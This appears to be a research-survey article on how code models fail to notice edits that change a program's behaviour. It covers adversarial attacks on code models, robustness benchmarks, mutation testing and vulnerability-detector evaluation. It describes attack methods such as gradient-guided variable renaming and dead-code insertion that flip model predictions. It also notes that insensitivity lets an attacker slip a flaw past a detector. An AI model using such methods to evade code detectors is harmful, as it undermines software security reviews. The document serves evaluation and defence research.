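# Insensitivity of code models to edits that change what a program does

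## Code models, program behaviour and adversarial examples

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. The smaller ones are encoders such as CodeBERT, which turn code into a list of numbers for another program to use. The largest are general language models, which read and write both code and prose. Programmers use code models to find bugs, search and document existing code, and write new code. A code model is insensitive when it keeps its answer after a small edit that changes what the program does and makes that answer wrong. Most research on the robustness of code models concerns the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which the model changes its answer after an edit that does not change what the program does.

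### What goes in and what comes out

The input may be a single function, a file or a whole repository, and the output depends on the task. A vulnerability detector labels the code vulnerable or safe. A summariser returns an English sentence describing what the code is for. A method-name predictor sees the body of a function without its name and guesses the name. Early work often used this task because any function that a programmer has named already comes with a correct answer. In output prediction, the model reads a function and one input and states what the function returns.

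In completion tasks, the model writes code rather than a statement about code. For instance, in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening line of a function and part of its body, let them write the rest, and ran unit tests on the result. In code search, the model returns an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of code or text, and the search system ranks functions by how close their vectors are to the query's vector.

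The tasks differ in how closely the right answer depends on the details of the code. Many slightly different functions can share a summary because it describes their purpose, but a single character can change the output a model should predict.

### When two programs behave the same

The following Python function tests whether a whole number is prime.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
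    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The function tries every number d from 2 up to n − 1 and returns False as soon as one divides n without a remainder. If a programmer renames d to k in both places where it occurs, the text changes but the function still returns the same result as before for every input. This is a behaviour-preserving edit, which most papers call semantics-preserving.

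Now suppose she leaves the names alone and negates the condition inside the loop, changing == to !=. The function then returns False as soon as it reaches a number that does not divide n. Every n above 2 has such a number, because n − 1 never divides it, so the edited function returns True only for 2. This one-character change is a behaviour-changing edit because the function now tests whether n equals 2 instead of whether n is prime.

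*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines equivalence for whole repositories. Two repositories are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and, on every possible input, have the same effects on the outside world and either return the same value or raise the same exception. One input is therefore enough to show that an edit changed behaviour, such as 7, which the original is_prime classifies as prime and the edited version does not. Showing that an edit preserved behaviour is much harder, because it requires accounting for all inputs, and no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs. Tests check only the inputs they include. The two versions of is_prime agree on 1, 2 and every composite number, so a test suite containing only those inputs would pass the broken function.

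Researchers therefore build equivalent programs with rewriting rules they have reason to trust, then run tests as a second check. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of 14 such rules everywhere it fitted in three Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test changed its outcome. They call this evidence rather than proof, which is reasonable because rules that look harmless can have exceptions. Replacing a + b with b + a is safe for numbers but wrong for strings. A method that nothing calls can still matter if the program inspects its own structure. Renaming can also break a program. If the programmer had renamed n instead of d, any code that called is_prime(n=7) would have stopped working.

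An edit can change a program's behaviour without changing the correct answer to the task. If the task is to predict what is_prime(8) returns, the correct answer is False both before and after the negation, but for is_prime(7) it changes from True to False. An answer-changing edit is one that alters both the behaviour and the correct answer, and only such an edit can show that a model is insensitive.

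### The usual adversarial example for code

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where researchers found that adding noise too faint for a person to see could make a network mislabel a picture. Any edit to source code is visible, and Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) remark in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* that some minor changes to a program can drastically change what it does. Instead of invisibility, research on code required that an edit preserve the program's behaviour. An adversarial example for a code model is a slightly edited program for which the correct answer is the same as before but the model's answer is different.

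*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) defines the problem formally, for small networks that are now mainly of historical interest. Given a program P for which a model M gives the correct answer y, so that M(P) = y, the attacker looks for a program P′ that behaves exactly like P but for which M gives a wrong answer, M(P′) = y_bad. The attacker chooses y_bad beforehand in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong answer in a non-targeted one.

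Yefet and colleagues allowed two kinds of edit, renaming a variable and declaring a variable that the program never uses, because neither needs deeper analysis to ensure that the program's behaviour stays the same. Ordinary training computes how a network's error would change if its weights shifted slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To choose a name, Yefet and colleagues instead held the weights fixed and computed how the error, measured against the wrong answer they wanted, would change if the variable's name shifted towards each other name in the vocabulary. They put the most promising name into the program and repeated the step if the model's answer had not changed. The attacker needs the weights of the model or of a similar one.

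Their best-known example is a Java method that sorts an array. code2vec, a network that predicts method names, initially predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable array to ttypes changed the prediction to "contains", at 99.97%. Keeping the original name but adding an unused integer called upperhexdigits at the end changed it to "escape", at 100%. Across three network designs and two programming languages, targeted attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time and non-targeted attacks up to 94%.

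*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger attacker, the "k-adversary", which applies a sequence q of k edits to a program x. The edits come from a fixed list that includes adding dead code, print statements and try-catch blocks as well as changing names. The attacker seeks the sequence that maximises L(w, q(x), y), where w is the model's weights, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. Because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with k, Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search into two steps. They enumerated the sequences with blanks where a name or a string should go, then filled the blanks using the same sort of calculation that Yefet and colleagues had used.

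Even a single edit could lower a model's score. Code2seq, another network that predicts method names, had an F1 score of 41.4, which measures the overlap between the words in the predicted name and those in the real one. Adding a print statement with well-chosen text lowered the score by 10.2 points, while one with random text lowered it by 3.8. Unrolling a loop, which gives the attacker no words to choose, lowered it by 0.4.

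Adding a print statement leaves the returned value unchanged but produces output, so by the stricter definition of Mahmud and colleagues it changes the program's behaviour. Whether an edit counts as preserving behaviour therefore depends on which effects one chooses to observe. The formula also keeps y fixed whatever the edits do to x. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that their approach could also use edits that introduce typical typos and bugs. After such an edit, y might be the wrong answer for the edited program, and a model that underwent adversarial training, which means learning from attacked programs with their original labels, could learn to overlook the bug.

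### How often the answers changed

An attack shows what a determined opponent can do. Rabin and colleagues wanted to know how often quite ordinary edits change a prediction. They trained three kinds of network on three collections of Java code, nine models in all, and had each predict method names before and after one of six edits: renaming a variable, swapping two independent statements, adding an unused string, exchanging for-loops and while-loops, turning a switch into a chain of ifs, and reversing a true-or-false variable along with everything that reads it. This gave them 2.8 million edited methods. Their main measure was the prediction change percentage:

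PCP = 100 × (edited methods whose predicted name differs from the original's) ÷ (all edited methods)

The share of predictions that changed ranged from 26% to 73%. Both extremes came from swapping two independent statements, with 26% for a graph-based network and 73% for code2vec trained on the smallest collection. Renaming one variable changed between a third and a half of predictions on average, depending on the type of network.

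The figures overstate the problem, because the models were often wrong before the edit and their wrong predictions changed much more often than their correct ones. On average, an edit changed 23% of code2vec's correct predictions, 20% of code2seq's and under 5% of the graph-based network's.

Large language models are far more capable, and their results are mixed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on the short Python functions of CRUXEval, a public benchmark for output prediction, and on two rewritten versions of them. For the first version, they swapped operands and blocks, exchanged loops and inserted dead code. For the second, they replaced the identifiers with common but irrelevant names from 50 large Python projects. They ran every rewritten function to confirm that it still gave the same output on the benchmark's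 input.

| Model | Original code | Rewritten syntax | Renamed identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 57.87% | 66.13% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.88% | 45.65% | 47.00% |

The scores of most smaller open models started much lower and changed by only a few points. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the end of 2025, lost almost a quarter of its correct answers, while Gemini 3 Pro lost hardly any. The edits may not explain all of GPT-5.2's fall, because its accuracy also dropped from 99% to 76% when Spiess and colleagues left the code and inputs unchanged and only reworded the instructions to mention types and exceptions. Some of that drop came from the model predicting exceptions where there were none, and they could not explain the rest. The near-perfect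 score seems to have depended partly on the familiar form of the benchmark.

Other recent tests also find large differences between models. In *TREAT* (2025), a suite of reliability tests for code models, every model did worse after behaviour-preserving edits. The performance of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, answering without a reasoning step, dropped by more than 20% on average, while that of reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped much less. Misleading comments, which have no effect when the program runs, caused the largest drops.

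Misleading names have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues put the identifiers from one function into another, unrelated one, and found that models' answers often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, wrote a summary that matched the names and contradicted the code. The models tested are now old, but the design improves on simply counting changed answers because it shows the direction of the change.

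The effect is smaller for coding agents, which are language models that can search a repository, run commands and edit files over many steps. Mahmud and colleagues had agents repair 54 real software issues, 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 randomly rewritten but equivalent copies. They tested 16 configurations, combining four models, two kinds of agent software and two benchmarks, for a total of 17,280 runs. The share of successful repairs fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 configurations. The largest drop was for Claude Opus 4.5, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. Because the rewrites were random, these drops are lower bounds on what rewrites chosen to cause failures could do. Token costs were also up to 23% higher in the rewritten copies. One agent found the odd edits in the project's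 history and undid them.

### What a stable answer leaves untested

In all of these experiments, a model counts as robust if its answers, or its rate of success, stay the same when the code is edited. A model that ignores its input and answers "sort" to every program would pass every one of these tests. Its prediction change percentage is zero, the best possible value. No attack can change a correct answer to a wrong one, no sequence of edits raises its loss, and its accuracy is the same on rewritten code as on the original.

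That model would be easy to catch because its accuracy on ordinary code would be very low. A less extreme case is harder to spot. Suppose a summariser writes "checks whether a number is prime" whenever it sees a loop, a remainder and a True or False at the end. It will usually be right, because programmers who write such code are usually testing for primes. It will also stay right when someone renames d to k, turns the for-loop into a while-loop or adds an unused variable. But it will write the same sentence for the version of is_prime with the negated condition, where the sentence is wrong. Tests of accuracy on ordinary code and of consistency under behaviour-preserving edits would both miss this mistake, because neither includes a program whose correct summary has changed.

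## The argument that a model should react when behaviour changes

The summariser's mistake of writing "checks whether a number is prime" for the negated version of is_prime has a simple general form. Let f be the model, so that f(x) is its answer for a program x, and let x′ be the same program after a small edit. Let O be an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers, such as a test suite or a human reader. For output prediction, the oracle can run the program.

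### The two faults side by side

After an edit, the correct answer may change or stay the same, and the model's answer may do either. Two of the four combinations are faults: the model keeps its answer when the correct answer changes, or changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same.

| | Model keeps its answer: f(x′) = f(x) | Model changes its answer: f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same: O(x′) = O(x) | Stable, as it should be | Oversensitivity |
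| Correct answer changes: O(x′) ≠ O(x) | Insensitivity | A reaction, which may be right or wrong |

This way of defining the faults comes from image classification. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defined both faults for an image that the classifier labels correctly and an edit no larger than some limit ε. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and some classifiers still labelled it 3. The definition of insensitivity also requires the edited image to have a correct label, since enough changes can make a digit unreadable. Similarly, an edit to code can stop the program from compiling, which leaves no return value to predict.

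Their definition of oversensitivity omits the condition O(x′) = O(x) and assumes that edits within the limit never change the correct label. Where that assumption is false, a model that responds to a real change counts as faulty. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), a paper on language models, includes the condition on the oracle in both definitions. For code, the assumption would fail if the limit were a number of characters. Renaming d to k in is_prime changes two characters and preserves the behaviour, while the negation changes one and breaks the function.

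Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image networks are both too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to changes that matter, partly because of the usual training loss. They built a network that can also run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. They then combined the numbers that determine the class of one image with all the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards on the result. The picture it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

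For text, Jia and Liang (2017) had already distinguished "oversensitivity" from "overstability" in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They illustrate overstability with a model that treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if they meant the same. In their experiment, sixteen models answered questions about passages. Adding a sentence to the passage that resembled the question but did not answer it lowered the models' average F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%.

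By the definitions in the table, that result is oversensitivity, because the models changed their answers even though the added sentence did not change the correct one. Jia and Liang called it overstability because they inferred that the models could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. A model that overlooks a difference between two sentences can therefore change an answer it should have kept. The two definitions classify a model's answers regardless of their cause.

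Later papers use several names for the same pair. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, kept close to Jia and Liang's terms and divided their tests into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Chen and colleagues called the oversensitive cases "fickle" and the insensitive ones "obstinate".

### Why both tests are necessary

A code model can be useless and still get a perfect score on one of the two tests. A model that answers "sort" to every program is never oversensitive. A function that gives a different answer to every distinct text, as a good checksum does in practice, is never insensitive, because two programs with different correct answers must differ somewhere in their text.

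A model can be stable under edits because it ignores most of its input. Niu and Bansal found this in DynoNet, a dialogue model for a game in which two bots, each with a private list, chat to find the one entry that both lists contain. The edits that had worked on other dialogue models, including negating verbs and swapping words for their opposites, had no effect on DynoNet. After further tests that replaced the bots' messages with random words, Niu and Bansal concluded that DynoNet ignored everything in a message except the names of entities.

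*ReDef* (2025) reports a similar result for code models that predict whether a change to a program introduces a defect. When the researchers reversed the logic of the changes, the models' F1 scores moved by at most 1.26%. *ReDef* calls this "pervasive robustness" and treats it as a sign that the models rely on surface cues. A study that tested only for stability would have rated the models highly. Individual predictions may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the F1 score.

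Showing that insensitivity is an error requires no theory of what it means for a model to understand code. Suppose the model is right about the original program, so f(x) = O(x), and keeps its answer after the edit, so f(x′) = f(x). If the edit changes the correct answer, so O(x′) ≠ O(x), then f(x′) = O(x) ≠ O(x′), and the model is wrong about the edited program.

The argument requires the model's original answer to have been right. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that is_prime(7) returns False. After the negation, the function does return False for 7, so a model that repeats its answer is now correct. A study that counts unchanged answers without checking the original ones will mix such cases with real failures.

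One could object that insensitivity is then just ordinary inaccuracy, since the model simply got x′ wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues show how far this is true. The summariser describes the negated `is_prime` as a test for primes. Suppose it correctly describes the one-line function `return n == 2`, which does the same thing for whole numbers. The model then gives different answers for two programs that have the same correct answer, so it looks oversensitive. If we compare the negated version with the original `is_prime` instead, the same mistake looks like insensitivity. If there is no limit on how much an edit may change, nearly any error fits both descriptions, depending on which program one compares it with. Tramèr and colleagues call an attack without a limit "trivial" because one could take any digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 and present it as an edited 8.

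Limiting the edit makes insensitivity a separate fault. The original is_prime differs from the negated version by one character, and the model handled the original correctly. Its mistake on the negated version cannot be due to the length of the function, an unfamiliar library or an obscure algorithm, because these are the same in both. An isolated error in a test set could have any of these causes.

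Accuracy on a test set may also miss the fault. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people can label many inputs that never occur in the data researchers sample for training and testing. The negated is_prime is probably one of them, since anyone who ran it a few times would notice the bug and fix it before publishing it. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on published code and still fail on most programs with a fresh mistake, where a bug detector is most useful. In any case, the objection applies equally to oversensitivity. An oversensitive model that was right about x is also simply wrong about x′, and researchers have still found it worthwhile to study that fault separately.

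Another objection is that "adversarial" implies an opponent, and no opponent is needed here. A programmer who types != instead of == is not trying to fool a model. But much of the work on oversensitivity, including that of Rabin and colleagues, does not need an opponent either. One of Jia and Liang's methods added a randomly chosen sentence that human reviewers had approved, without using the model at all. This alone lowered the F1 score of one of the strongest systems from 80.0% to 46.9%.

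Tests with typical mistakes estimate how often a model will fail in normal use, but attackers can also exploit insensitivity. An attacker who wants to add an undetected flaw to code that a detector has already classified as safe needs an edit that changes what the code does but not how the detector classifies it.

### How far the two faults mirror each other

A model that was right before an edit only has to repeat its answer, unless the edit changes the correct answer. It then needs a different answer, but that answer can be wrong too. If the summariser output "sorts a list" for the negated is_prime, it would no longer count as insensitive, but its summary would still be wrong.

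Tests that check only for a change demand little of a model. Niu and Bansal's Should-Change tests require the model's reply to an edited message to differ from its reply to the original, without specifying the new reply. In their example, a customer says "I don't want some coffee" instead of "I want some coffee". They acknowledge that some edited messages may not correspond to any task the system can perform, in which case an apology would be acceptable.

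The technical-support model failed even this test. Adding a negation to the messages should have made its replies less like the reference replies to the original messages, but its F1 score for technical verbs barely changed, from 5.94 to 6.06. The score was already so low, however, that it had little room to fall.

The same problem affects a more recent experiment, which edited the descriptions of programming tasks rather than programs. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and swapped a key word for its opposite, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times in succession. They gave the new descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all current in mid-2025, and ran the resulting programs on the original problems' tests. If a program passed, the model had presumably repeated the old solution.

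By this measure, the models reacted in only 54% of cases when the description kept the original function name. They probably solved the new problem correctly in even fewer cases, because a broken program also fails the original tests, and the models had failed around 8–15% of the problems before any edit. The versions that reason before answering did no better.

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that researchers should measure "differential sensitivity", or whether a model's answers stay stable when an edit is noise and adapt when it changes the task. Measuring both is better than measuring either alone, although a full measure would also have to check that the new answers are correct.

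### Changes that should make no difference

A model should not have to react to a change in behaviour in every task. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, state the stronger requirement that a model should give different outputs for programs that behave differently, whatever the task. Under that requirement, a model that correctly predicted the result of is_prime(8) would have to change its prediction after the negation, even though the correct result is still the same.

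Whole classes of behaviour are irrelevant to other tasks. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained models to predict the type of each expression in a program, such as number or string. One of their sample programs extracts the red component of a colour with the expression v >> 16, which shifts the binary digits of v by 16 places. Changing 16 to 8 would make the program compute a different number, but the result would still be a number, so a type predictor should not change its prediction.

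Natural language has the same complication. Chen and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which the first may or may not imply the second. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should have some outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the sentence odd, but the implication still holds because it depends on "we should go out and have fun".

Some answers are also easier to change in one direction than in the other. When Chen and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates, they replaced words with antonyms only in duplicate pairs, because swapping one word is unlikely to make two different questions mean the same. Similarly, a random edit can easily break a working function but will rarely repair a broken one. A test built from random edits will therefore mostly measure whether a model detects new bugs rather than fixes.

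The requirement that a model react should apply only to edits that change the correct answer. A change in the program's behaviour is just a reason to check whether the correct answer has changed too.

### What it takes to be sure

Tests of insensitivity are easier to justify than tests of oversensitivity in one respect, because it is much easier to prove that an edit changed a program's behaviour than to prove that it did not. A study of oversensitivity may include a few edits that changed the behaviour without anyone noticing, and it will then count the model's correct reactions to them as errors.

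Correct answers, however, are easier to obtain when an edit preserves behaviour. If the answer depends only on behaviour, the old one remains correct. If the edit changes behaviour, someone must find out whether the correct answer has changed and, if so, to what. Running the edited program is enough for output prediction, but for a summary, a person may have to read the code and judge. Bielik and Vechev note that for many properties of programs, no algorithm can always compute the correct answer, so conventional analysis tools only approximate it.

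Jacobsen and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues both call oversensitivity and insensitivity "complementary", which fits better than "dual" because it implies only that a model can fail in either way. "Dual" does not seem to be in use in research on code models, although exchanging "=" and "≠" in both conditions does turn the definition of one fault into that of the other. The term describes the faults well when there are only two possible answers. If a detector that must say either "vulnerable" or "safe" was right about x, it is right about x′ exactly when its answer changes or stays the same along with the correct one. With three or more possible answers, keeping the old answer is still sufficient when the correct one has not changed, but switching to another is no longer sufficient when it has. The difference in what researchers must prove remains however many answers there are.

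### How the usual framing leaves these edits out

Behaviour-preserving edits dominate research on robustness, probably because they are much easier to use than edits that change behaviour, since the old answer still applies after the edit. Most of this work uses metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs when nobody knows the correct value of either. For example, a tester may not know the sine of x but does know that sin(π − x) equals sin(x), and can run a program on both inputs and compare the results. For code models, the usual relation is that equivalent programs should get the same answer.

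*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of this kind, which used 121 different edits in total. Renaming identifiers was the most common kind, appearing in 86.5% of the studies. The review defines the method by edits that preserve behaviour, and its criteria exclude research that uses "semantic-altering (i.e., non-metamorphic)" edits as attacks. It does not claim that the excluded edits are unimportant, but it covers only part of robustness because it does not examine whether models react when they should.

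The line between edits a model should react to and edits it should ignore is also less clear than the definition suggests. Asgari and colleagues accept changes to whole numbers in Bielik and Vechev's type prediction task. These changes alter what a program computes but not its types. In such cases, the edit has to preserve the correct answer to the task, but not the program's behaviour.

Metamorphic testing can also require outputs to change. Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule for how the output should change after a given change in the input. For example, the output of f(x) = x² should quadruple when x doubles. Their list of relations from earlier work includes "Semantic Difference", under which inputs that are not equivalent should not produce equivalent outputs. This relation comes from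 a 2024 paper on language models that retrieve documents, and Akhond and Uddin do not include it among the nine relations their own system uses. As a rule for code models, it would share the weaknesses of Nguyen and colleagues' requirement, since it forbids the old answer even where that answer is still correct and accepts any new answer, right or wrong.

Work on attacks has a similar gap in its vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) describes CODA, a method for finding adversarial examples. CODA guides its search with "reference inputs", which are programs that resemble the input x but that the model classifies differently. In the paper's main example, x is a sorting function, which the model labels "sort" with 96.52% confidence. The reference input checks for palindromes, and the model labels it "palindrome" with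 99.98% confidence. CODA rewrites the sorting function with while-loops and variable names like those in the palindrome function, and the model then labels it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

Tian and colleagues describe the reference input as an "invalid" but successful adversarial example. It is invalid because it does not behave like x, and successful because the model gives a different answer. But the model's answer for the palindrome function was correct, so in this "successful attack" the model told two programs apart as it should. Labelling the palindrome function "sort" would have been a real mistake, but the example would then be neither valid nor successful under these definitions.

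The distinction does appear in research on explaining predictions. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) wanted to show programmers at Facebook why a model had flagged their code. They did this by finding a small edit that would stop the model from flagging it. One model predicted that a change would make a program slower, and the explanation was that the warning would disappear if the programmer called genSimple instead of genHandle. For this task, a program's behaviour has to include its speed, even though speed does not affect the returned value.

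Cito and colleagues set three conditions for such an explanation. The model's answer must change, the correct answer must change too, and the edited code must look natural, like the code the model was trained on. The second condition separates a legitimate change of answer from a robustness fault. If only the model's answer changes, the edit has exposed oversensitivity and explains nothing about the code.

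Their algorithm cannot enforce this condition, because it has no access to the correct answers. They argue that a fairly accurate model will usually change its answer only when the correct answer has changed, at least on natural code. In a small study, three engineers and researchers looked at 30 predictions with explanations and correctly judged in 26 cases whether the model was right. An explanation that made no sense was the clearest sign that the model was wrong. The explanations give people a way to notice oversensitivity but not insensitivity, because the algorithm keeps only the edits that change the model's answer and discards every edit the model should have reacted to but didn't.

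## How test pairs are built and reactions scored

To test whether a model reacts to an edit, researchers need pairs of programs that look nearly the same but have different correct answers. They either break working programs on purpose or collect real bugs from a project's history, where the versions before and after a fix form a pair.

### Making a pair

Software engineers have deliberately broken programs since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are, as Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017) recount in *Mutation Testing Advances*. A tool makes one small change to a program, following a rule called a mutation operator, and the changed copy is called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. If many mutants survive, the tests would probably miss real bugs too. Researchers who study code models use mutants to evaluate the models instead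 of the tests.

Suppose a researcher is testing output prediction on the function is_prime. She runs the function's tests to make sure it works, then asks the model what is_prime(7) returns. If the model correctly answers True, she applies an operator that negates comparisons, which turns == into !=. She runs the tests again, and the mutant fails the one for 7, so its behaviour has changed. She also checks that the correct answer to her question has changed, which it has for 7 but would not have for 8. Finally, she asks the model what the mutant returns for 7. The model should see only one version at a time, since otherwise it could find the edit by comparing them.

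For tasks with less definite answers, it helps to turn the question into a choice. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a description of a function and its code and asked whether the two matched. If the model accepted the original code, they mutated the code and asked again. The correct answer should then be "no", because the code had changed but the description had not. Their score is the share of mutants the model rejected, excluding programs whose original version it had wrongly rejected.

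The choice of program also matters, because a model might fail on a mutant whose code is written in a style that was rare in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had each model write solutions to 164 programming problems and then tested it on its own code. But many of these programs were already faulty. Code Llama's Java solutions, for instance, passed the tests for only 30% of the problems.

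### Mutation operators

Most of the edits in these studies belong to a few families.

| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | `if a == b:` | `if a != b:` |
| Arithmetic operator | `total = a + b` | `total = a - b` |
| Boundary | `if a < b:` | `if a <= b:` |
| Removed check | `if balance < 0: return True` | `return True` |
| Swapped arguments | `divide(total, count)` | `divide(count, total)` |
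| Removed definition | `data = 10; return data + 1` | `return data + 1` |

The operators differ in how much behaviour they change. Negating a comparison reverses the condition for every input, whereas moving a boundary changes the result only when the two sides are equal. In is_prime, changing n < 2 to n <= 2 gives a wrong result only for 2. According to the documentation of PIT, a mutation tool for Java, tests generally detect negated conditions more easily than shifted boundaries.

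Removing a definition is a cruder edit. In Python, the example in the table stops with an error because `data` no longer has a value, unless the program defines another variable called `data` elsewhere. In Java, the same edit would usually stop the program from compiling. Researchers have to discard mutants that do not compile, which Papadakis and colleagues call "stillborn".

A model's score depends on the mix of mutation operators. Li and Shin tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an experiment with 2,400 mutants in six programming languages. GPT-3.5 rejected 51% of the mutants with a deleted statement, but only 26% of those with a changed comparison and 21% of those with a changed constant. GPT-4's scores ranged from 81.5% for changed comparisons to 90.3% for changed arithmetic operators. Both models are old, but the spread is a reason to report results for each mutation operator separately.

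### Equivalent mutants

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If we change == to <= in is_prime, the condition becomes n % d <= 0. In Python, the remainder from dividing by a positive number is never negative, so the new condition is true exactly when the old one was.

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of all mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave the same as the original program. Leaving these mutants in a test set makes models look less sensitive than they are, because a model that correctly keeps its answer is scored as having missed a change. If a fifth of the mutants were equivalent, a perfect model would seem to miss a fifth of the edits.

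No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, but tools can remove some of them. For example, PIT's operator that makes a method return false skips methods that already always return false. Shu and colleagues tested other detectors on about 4,400 pairs of Java and C programs and got the best results from small code models they had trained for the purpose. But using a code model to choose pairs for testing another code model would be questionable, because both models may miss the same changes.

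Running the programs is safer. If a test passes on the original and fails on the mutant, the two programs differ, as long as the test gives the same result each time it runs on the same code. Passing tests do not prove that the programs are equivalent. Suppose the loop in is_prime starts at 3 instead of 2. The mutant no longer tries 2 as a divisor, but it still rejects every even number above 4, because half of the number is a divisor that the loop still tries. It is wrong only about 4, which it classifies as prime. This mutant would pass a test suite that covered every number up to a million except 4, just as the equivalent one with <= would.

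The usual solution is to keep only mutants that fail a test. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that writes new tests to catch mutants. The engineers who review those tests never encounter an equivalent mutant, because each test fails on its mutant but not on the original. Mutants written by a language model also need this check. Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, asked earlier Claude models for deliberately broken functions, and 127 of 400 were correct.

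This filter also discards mutants that behave differently but pass the available tests, such as the one that fails only on 4. The remaining mutants have faults that are easier to expose, so a model may do worse on subtle mistakes than its score suggests.

### Pairs from bug fixes and security patches

Mutants are easy to make, and a test can confirm that each one is broken, but programmers may not make the same mistakes as a mutation tool. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) tested a classifier trained to detect places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on artificial bugs like those it had learned from. On real bugs from GitHub, its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, fell by 7%, and its recall, the share of bugs it found, fell by 56%. The fall is partly due to training only on artificial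 bugs, but it shows that a model can react to mutants and miss most real mistakes of the same general type.

Natural pairs avoid this problem. When a developer fixes a security flaw, the function is vulnerable before the fix and should be safe after it. But it is hard to know which functions contained the flaw. Most collections label every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although developers often tidy up nearby code or adjust other functions in the same commit (a saved set of changes).

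*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares hand-checked samples from seven earlier datasets. In six of them, only 24% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. The paper's own dataset, PrimeVul, uses stricter rules, such as accepting a function only if the fix changed no other function, and 86% to 92% of its labels were correct.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look insensitive. If a function was safe both before and after the commit, a detector that calls both versions safe is right both times but is scored as having missed a vulnerability. Some collections reduce this risk by running the program to confirm the flaw. For example, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) included 1,541 pairs verified this way.

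Even a correct label may depend on code the model isn't given. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) describe a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine learning library, that divides by a parameter called num_splits. The function can crash if another part of the program passes it zero, but it is safe if every caller checks the value first. Risse and colleagues found that more than 90% of the functions they examined in the most popular datasets could not be classified without such context.

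Missing context makes some unchanged verdicts defensible. A detector might call a function safe before and after a patch because it assumes that callers check their inputs, or call both versions vulnerable because the patched one could still fail under a different assumption. But missing context does not excuse failing to distinguish the versions at all, since a version that checks for zero is safer against division by zero than one that does not, whoever calls it. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with findings that state the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, which a reviewer can compare with the known flaw.

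### The four outcomes

A detector that judges both versions of a function can get both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. Most later papers use the names that Ding and colleagues gave these four outcomes.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-C, correct | Flagged | Cleared | Right |
| P-V, both vulnerable | Flagged | Flagged | None |
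| P-B, both benign | Cleared | Cleared | None |
| P-R, reversed | Cleared | Flagged | Wrong |

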